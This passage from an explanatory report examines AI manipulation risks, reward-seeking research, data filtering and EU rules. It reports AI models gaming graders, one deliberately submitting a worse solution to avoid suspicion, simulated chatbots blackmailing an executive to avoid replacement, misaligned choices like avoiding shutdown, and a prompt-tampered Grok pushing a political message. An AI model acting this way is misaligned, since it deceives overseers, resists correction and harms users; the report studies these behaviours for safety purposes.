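The same language model served as the juror and identified the unfair tactics. Real people may react differently. Hackenburg and colleagues found that telling a model to use fabricated information didn't make it more persuasive to people, and repetition alone sometimes persuades simulated listeners. A model that learned from real people's reactions might therefore fabricate less than Wei's prosecutor, though the reward model in Hackenburg's experiment made open models slightly less accurate.

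Dalmiere and colleagues' results also suggest that the gains would be smaller with real people. In their experiment, 835 Americans read texts on ten political issues. Adding fine-tuning on persuasive arguments to the conspiracy training shifted readers' attitudes by a further 0.30 standard deviations. A later stage taught the model to prefer arguments that had moved earlier readers more, but this added only 0.03, which could easily be due to chance.

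### Learning to please the grader

Besides specific tricks, a model might learn a more general strategy of working out what the scoring process rewards and aiming for that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because, as long as the grader rewards what the developer intended, a model that aims for a high score behaves just like one that aims to follow those intentions.

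The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what models believed. They made two copies of the same model and trained each on a different set of thousands of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other implied the reverse. They then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

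| Version of o3, an OpenAI model | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version's honesty depended largely on what it predicted would score well. On 14 coding tests, models also sided more with the grader as training went on, though the trend was stronger on some tests than others.

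These versions of o3 had no safety training, and almost all the tests involved code, so the figures don't describe the o3 that people used. But Højmark and colleagues cite signs of the same tendency in other models. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's activations detected signs that it was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned one. Anthropic also documented a Claude Mythos model that obtained a test's answers without permission and deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

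A grader is usually a program, so a model can score well without manipulating any reader. But if the score depends on users' reactions, manipulating them could raise it. A reward-seeking model would then have a general reason to work out what each user wants to hear, and knowledge of public opinion could help it guess.

A model could also seek reward to serve some further aim. Højmark and colleagues distinguish models that seek approval for its own sake from models that seek it to protect something else, for example to avoid being modified. They can't distinguish the two with their method, and their results include no case of a model manipulating users to avoid being replaced.

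### How confident reviewers are about current models

A model is misaligned when its aims or behaviour conflict with what its developer intends. Anthropic argues in its *Risk Report* (2026) that its models are very unlikely to have unknown misalignment that is both severe and present in most situations, and that the expected harm from misalignment that appears only in certain situations is low. A chatbot that exploits one user in fifty would be an example of the second kind. But the report's stated limitations include the possibilities that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that the second kind of misalignment is harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

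Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed these arguments for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

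The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions. The reviewers' finding of low risk depends on the models' limited abilities, so the risk may not stay low as models improve. The review is about catastrophic harm, so it offers little guidance on whether a chatbot flatters lonely users to get better ratings.

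### When an operator gives the instruction

An operator can get a chatbot to push a message without this training. On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations on the social network X. According to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), one reply went to a baseball podcast that had asked about a player's statistics. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt that morning that directed it to give a specific response on a political topic.

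SpaceDaily reported that Grok told one user its creators at xAI had instructed it to address the subject. A chatbot's account of its own instructions can be wrong, but xAI confirmed there had been an instruction. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), the company said the change had bypassed its normal review process. It promised extra checks, round-the-clock monitoring and to make its prompts public. The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February.

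The episode shows that an operator can redirect a widely used chatbot by changing its prompt. Whoever did so here didn't have to retrain the model or know anything about its users' opinions. Nobody measured whether readers changed their minds, and the replies were so out of place that people noticed within hours, so the episode is not evidence of successful persuasion. Velez and colleagues' covert assistant was much subtler and had very little effect on opinions.

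Instructions can also have effects beyond those they specify. In July 2025, xAI removed another directive after Grok started producing toxic posts. Patrick Hall, who teaches machine learning, said in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that models don't precisely understand such prompts. So an operator may be responsible for chatbot behaviour it didn't intend.

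### The nearer danger and the less visible one

Deliberate manipulation by people using AI is arguably the nearer danger. It has already happened, in the Grok episode and in the influence operations that OpenAI reported, and it doesn't require the AI to have new abilities or hidden aims. People also have lasting goals, so an operator who wants to defeat a law can push every user in the same direction and use survey data to decide where to push hardest. A chatbot that has merely learned to win approval would agree with the law's supporters and opponents alike, which might harm individuals but wouldn't amount to a campaign.

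The reason to worry about the system itself is that its behaviour would be hard to notice. The people who changed or approved Grok's prompt could have been found or could have come forward, and anyone with access could read the prompt. A tendency that comes from training is spread through the model's weights, and the developer may not know it is there. It might appear only with a few users, as in the simulation, and standard tests might miss it. Reward-seeking could also lead a model to behave well whenever its input suggests that someone is grading it.

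Both arguments can be right, because one concerns how likely manipulation is and the other how likely anyone is to discover it. A company could also cause the less visible kind of manipulation unintentionally, by rewarding its chatbot for engagement and never checking how the chatbot achieves it. One way to check is to give the chatbot the same request from two users who differ only in their described traits and compare the replies, as Williams and colleagues did. The check has to use cues that the chatbot learned to respond to, and only the company has the training conversations that would show what those cues are.

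## Would withholding opinion data reduce the risk?

Withholding opinion data would probably do little to stop AI systems from manipulating people. Almost all writing contains clues to how people think, so this information is harder to remove from training data than a narrow technical subject. Users can also give a model documents that it never saw in training. The case for restricting data on the outcomes of persuasion attempts is stronger, because that data is scarcer and more useful to a manipulator.

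### Banning research on human weaknesses

Skladany wants lawmakers to create "datarails", a list of information that developers may not use in training. He contrasts them with guardrails, which limit what a finished model writes. He argues that developers can't foresee every trick users will try against guardrails, but they can check a training set before using it.

The list would start with behavioural economics and neuroscience. It would cover research on framing (how wording affects a choice between the same options), anchoring (how a first number sways later guesses), loss aversion and herd behaviour, as well as studies of how time pressure, rewards and punishments affect decisions. Skladany expects lawmakers to add other subjects over time, such as child development.

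He answers three objections:

- **Cost.** Retraining a model is expensive but possible, and cleaning a dataset is easier than policing uploads from hundreds of millions of people. He points out that Chinese censors have managed to remove discussion of Tiananmen Square from a whole country's internet.
- **Rediscovery.** A model might work out human weaknesses from the way people write to each other. Skladany accepts this, but doesn't think a future possibility excuses companies from acting now.
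- **Enforcement.** Companies could document what they removed and disclose a random sample of their training data. Governments could question models to find forbidden knowledge and pay hackers who extract it. Foreign companies would probably comply to keep their access to the US market.

Random sampling would be a weak check. If one document in 100,000 is on the forbidden list, an inspector who draws 10,000 documents has about a 90% chance of finding none. Searching the whole dataset for particular terms would work better, at least for research that uses those terms.

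The objection that a model could rediscover manipulation techniques without the research is harder to answer. A seller who opens with a high price is using anchoring, and pretraining text is full of haggling, sales pitches and advertisements by people who have never read a paper on it. The simulated chatbot that flattered a vulnerable 2% of users learned whom to flatter from their ratings, so excluding behavioural research from its training data would not have prevented this.

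Some evidence supports Skladany. Digital twins reproduced people's tendency to accept a default option in a classic published experiment but not in a new one, which suggests that models learn some biases from published descriptions. A ban might remove that knowledge. But the most persuasive chatbots in the large political experiments relied mainly on making many factual claims, which doesn't require knowledge of any named bias.

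Skladany's opening example also involves information that did not come from opinion data. In an Anthropic simulation, chatbots with access to an executive's emails found that the company planned to replace them and that the executive was having an affair, which they often threatened to reveal. The chatbots read the emails in their context, and they could have learned about blackmail over an affair from the many novels that describe it.

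A ban would also take useful knowledge away from ordinary people. A patient may want to know why "90% survive" sounds better than "10% die", and someone buying a car may want to recognise a sales tactic. Skladany would allow exceptions for medical and public health research, and for educational tools kept separate from other AI programs and the internet. Those exceptions wouldn't help people who ask a general chatbot such questions.

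### Three routes into a system

If a polling organisation publishes a file on attitudes to AI in hiring, the file can reach a model in three ways. A developer may collect it along with billions of other documents for pretraining. A lobbying firm may use it to fine-tune an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) to predict who will object. Or the firm may put the file in a model's context, by pasting in the tables or letting the model look them up.

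| Safeguard | Pretraining | Later fine-tuning | Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer filters the training data | Blocks what the filter recognises | Makes it harder to teach the subject | Doesn't block it |
| Publisher blocks automated collection | Blocks it unless copies exist elsewhere | Doesn't block manual downloads | Blocks some automatic searches, but not pasting |
| Licence forbids training | Blocks companies that obey it | Blocks users who obey it | Doesn't block it unless the licence also covers this use |
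| Publisher gives data only to approved people | Blocks it unless the data leaks | Blocks everyone without approval | Blocks everyone without approval |
| Model provider monitors its customers | Doesn't block it | Can block it on the provider's own service | Can block it on the provider's own service |

Once somebody has downloaded both an open-weight model and the data, only the law can still restrict what they do with them.

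### What filtering has achieved

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether filtering could keep a model ignorant of a dangerous subject. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, the words and pieces of words that models process. The aim was to remove knowledge related to biological weapons, which the researchers measured with relatively harmless questions on the same topics. The filter had two stages:

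1. Software searched each document for terms on a list, such as "pathogen", and passed on any document with at least two of them.
2. A small classifier estimated how likely each of those documents was to contain hazardous material, and removed the ones that scored above a threshold.

This filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every pretraining document the term search had flagged, about 8% of the total.

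The filtered models scored about as low as random guessing on one version of the test, with no apparent loss in unrelated subjects. The researchers then fine-tuned them on about 300 million tokens of the missing material. The models improved but still scored well below the unfiltered one. Safeguards added after pretraining failed after less than a tenth as much fine-tuning.

Filtering did not stop the models from using hazardous material in their context. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. Filtering had removed facts but was designed to preserve the general ability to read a passage and answer questions about it. A second technique, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text, did impair these answers. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker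 who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

O'Brien (2026) wrote that the earlier paper may have overstated how well filtering works. It had argued that a model adds little when its user already has the documents, because the user could just read them. O'Brien now thinks this was a mistake, having seen how much AI agents help even with work he knows how to do. The same applies to opinion data, since a campaigner who can read a poll without help would still need a model to turn it into thousands of individual replies in an afternoon.

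Filters have had very different effects in other subjects:

- Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical words and passages from within documents. On two sets of medical exam questions, their filtered models did about as well as random guessing. The largest predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computing. It showed no noticeable loss on multiple-choice questions in other subjects, but its answers to the public's health questions were about a tenth as correct.
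- Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on related questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where random guessing would score 25%. The filter therefore removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing.
- AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot removed hacking material from the training of a very large model but kept general coding skills. The model scored 81.0% on a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures.

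The three projects used different models, filters and tests, so their results aren't directly comparable. Moonshot's reduction may have been small because a good programmer can work out much of hacking from ordinary coding. Manipulation is probably similar, because a model that understands conversation already has most of the skills manipulation requires.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as writing abusive text, which require no precise knowledge. If so, filtering out surveys could stop a model from quoting a Pew percentage, which is precise knowledge, but leave it just as likely to flatter an anxious user, which is a tendency.

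Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a method that might let developers remove a subject from some versions of a model and keep it in others. The model has a separate compartment for each sensitive subject. When it trains on virology, for example, only the virology compartment changes, and the developer can later delete that compartment or leave it in place for approved users. With four subjects, one training run produces 16 possible versions of the model. Behavioural research could in principle have its own compartment, which would make Skladany's medical exception easier to apply. But Anthropic has not used the method in any Claude model, and warns that some subjects may be too entangled with general knowledge to separate. How people make decisions could easily be one of them.

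Developers also have a commercial reason not to filter heavily. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) finds that, with enough computing power, a language model can perform best when its training data has no quality filter. That research concerns low-quality text, not dangerous subjects, but it suggests that discarding text may hurt performance more as developers use more computing power.

### Could reading about manipulation make a model manipulative?

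A separate argument for filtering is that a model may imitate the AI behavior described in its training data. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested this with four models whose training data differed only in its text about AI. Each model answered 4,174 questions that described a situation and offered two actions, one of which was misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown or deceiving its developers. Only some questions matched scenarios in documents that the researchers had written with other models and added to the training data.

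| Training text | Misaligned choices, matching questions | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text, plus about 1% on AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text, plus about 1% on AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped, but adding examples of AI behaving well helped much more, so Tice and colleagues recommend adding such examples instead of trying to remove every bad one. In many of the documents they added, an AI considers a harmful action and decides against it. The filtered model had been trained on almost no text about AI in such situations, so it had little basis for recognising what was wrong with the harmful choice. The researchers still see a use for filtering especially risky details, such as how developers monitor a model's reasoning.

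These models were small and only chose between two written options, so the results don't show how a current chatbot would act. Whether the harm from bad examples lasted depended on when they appeared in training. After identical post-training, the model trained on them throughout made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text. But adding them only late in training could leave a lasting increase in misaligned choices.

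The experiment is only indirectly relevant to opinion data, because surveys describe what people think, not how an AI behaves. But it suggests an alternative to Skladany's ban. Developers could keep research on human weaknesses in the training data and add examples of assistants that notice a user's weakness and don't exploit it. Tice and colleagues did not test whether this reduces manipulation of real users.

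### What one more dataset adds

A dataset's marginal effect is how much less a system could do if it had all public data except that dataset. For most opinion data, this effect is probably small.

In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, TurnTrout (2025) says that writing about AI risk might make models behave worse. TurnTrout doesn't ask people to stop, because withholding their writing would make no difference among trillions of other tokens, and thinks developers should change the training instead.

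In an experiment at Anthropic, researchers trained models on documents stating that Claude often cheats to get a high score, and this roughly doubled cheating in the largest model. They used up to 150 million tokens (about 112 million words), and most of the change had appeared by 59 million. Few groups could write that much about a single threat, and Anthropic's usual post-training cancelled the increase in cheating. The case for discussing a threat only in private is therefore strongest when the idea is new, hard to think of and unusually dangerous.

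A survey file is much smaller than the text Tice and colleagues added to change a model's behaviour. A file with 3,500 respondents, 100 answers from each and 15 tokens per answer contains about 5 million tokens. That is about a thousandth of what they added, and 0.001% of the text in their experiment.

A dataset's token count can understate its effect, though. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit from a tenth as many documents when they added them near the end of training. Fine-tuning a model on one survey makes that survey a large part of the later training. If a user pastes the survey into the context, it may be most of the model's input.

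Withholding data may also have little effect when one publisher does it but a larger effect when all of them do. If 20 pollsters each asked 1,000 randomly chosen people the same question, their combined margin of error would be about 0.7 percentage points, and it would hardly change if one of them withheld its results. If 19 withheld them, it would rise to 3.1 points. That is still accurate enough for someone who wants to know which groups oppose a law, so nearly every pollster would have to withhold its results to keep that person from finding out.

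People who replied to the LessWrong poster applied similar reasoning to personal posts. One said the important question was how much posting adds to the risk people already face, since an extremely persuasive AI could reach its target in other ways, including through somebody more gullible. Others pointed out that people publish because they want to be understood. This makes it easier to cooperate, build a reputation and get help, and AI could increase these benefits along with the dangers.

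Another reply suggested that a trusted AI rephrase everything a person posts, to hide clues in their style. This would protect some writers more than others, because models also identify authors by their subject matter.

Releasing persuasion-outcome data probably has a larger marginal effect, because much less of it is public. If Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had released all of their nearly 19,000 conversations with the results, the release would have contained about six times as many conversations as the public Talk2AI collection.

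### What people would lose

Withholding opinion data would make it harder for social scientists to check one another's work. Outside researchers could expose the weaknesses of digital twins partly because the Twin-2K-500 data was public. Without that release, there would be less evidence against exaggerated claims about what AI can predict.

Withholding opinion data would also favour organisations that can collect their own. If Pew stopped publishing surveys on AI, a developer that opposed a law on AI in hiring could still commission a private poll or study what users tell its chatbot. The law's supporters might be unable to do either, and journalists would lose the evidence that most US adults expect AI to lead to fewer jobs. A government could also more easily claim public support for an unpopular policy.

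Withholding opinion data might also make models represent people less well. Without surveys, a model would learn about public opinion mainly from people who write a lot online, and those who seldom post would have less influence on its answers. Researchers have found that models' answers match the views of some groups more closely than others, and further training on survey answers brings models' predictions closer to what groups think.

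Removing research on manipulation from training data could make manipulation harder to detect. O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into harmful replies, even after safety training. The most effective remedy for the dishonest courtroom prosecutor used another model to identify each unfair tactic, a task that requires knowledge of such tactics.

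### Options for publishers

Publishers don't have to choose between releasing everything and releasing nothing.

| Option | What a manipulator could still get | Main cost to others |
|---|---|---|
| Publish totals only | Which broad groups object, and their stated reasons | Nobody outside can reanalyse the answers |
| Give microdata to approved researchers | The totals, and any leaked copies | Slower access, and unfair refusals |
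| Forbid AI training in the licence | Everything, by ignoring the licence | Less legitimate research that uses AI |
| Publish microdata after a delay | The totals now and the rest later | Slower checking of results |
| Restrict persuasion-outcome data | Average results, and data from their own trials | Harder to check persuasion research |

Publishing only totals would hide which worries tend to be held by the same people, which a campaign planner could use to choose an argument. It would still show how opposition varies by age or party if the publisher reports those groups separately. Releasing totals immediately and individual responses later, as Pew often does, informs the public debate while keeping the detailed data from campaigns when it is new.

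A delay is most useful when opinion is changing quickly. In Pew's surveys of adults under 30, the share more concerned than excited about AI rose 8 points in each of two years, so a campaign using year-old figures would have been 8 points off each time. The relationships between answers may change more slowly. If people who distrust companies also tended to fear AI two years ago, they probably still do.

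Licences are hard to enforce because outsiders can't search the training data of commercial models. They are more likely to restrain a university or a large company than a fraudster.

Controlled access is stronger because it doesn't depend on every recipient obeying a notice. O'Brien and colleagues share the documents they used to teach models hazardous biology only with people who register, and they withheld the text that their filters had removed. They also suggest that a provider could connect its model to a sensitive database only when a trusted user is asking. A survey archive could similarly let approved researchers use AI on its microdata without adding the data to anyone's training set.

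The case for controlled access is strongest for persuasion-outcome data, especially full conversations linked to changes in belief. Researchers could publish their methods, average effects and a few transcripts, and show the full records only to those checking the work. This would make building a persuasive system more expensive, but not prohibitively so. Paying participants for a dataset like the political reward model's would cost about $190,000. The hazardous biology documents and their tests cost over $200,000 to make, and O'Brien and colleagues think that such costs may become an important obstacle for attackers. Costs of this size might deter a small fraud ring, but a state could easily pay them. A company with a popular chatbot can also observe its users' reactions without buying any data.

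### Rules on use

Laws can also restrict manipulation itself, regardless of what data a system learned from. Germany's regulator, in Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, lists four conditions that must all hold for the EU AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation to apply:

1. Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
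3. The aim or the effect is to materially distort people's behaviour.
4. This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities.

A chatbot that tricks worried young adults into paying for a fake retraining course would probably meet all four conditions. Velez and colleagues' covert assistant is a harder case because it had a hidden aim but changed opinions on basic income only slightly. The European Commission's *Recital 29*, which explains the Act's ban, gives damage to physical or psychological health or to financial interests as its main examples of significant harm. Someone who changes their mind about a policy may have suffered none of these, even if the same system has changed enough minds to decide an election.

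The EU AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques might also apply to a chatbot that has learned to flatter vulnerable users without anyone intending it. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban applies even without intent to manipulate. A company might still argue that a habit nobody designed isn't "purposefully manipulative". Filtering out surveys would not have prevented this habit, so a rule that covers effects can address a danger that would remain if opinion data were withheld.

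Enforcement has only recently begun. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. In September, Denmark's digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, announced in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) that it had completed its first inspections for banned AI practices, including in the telemarketing industry. The EU may also restrict manipulative design more broadly. A leaked draft would ban ten such practices online, according to Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026).

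Manipulation is harder for inspectors to detect when it happens in private conversations and affects only some users. With access to a model, they could compare its replies to different kinds of users, or look for hidden instructions from the company that runs it. Neither method would catch a covert foreign operator running an open-weight model on its own computers.

Restricting data can hinder an operator like that even if it doesn't cooperate, but only if it can't get equivalent data elsewhere. The operator could not easily reconstruct thousands of private conversations with measured changes in belief, but it could still find likely opponents through news reports and public posts, as GoLaxy planned to do.
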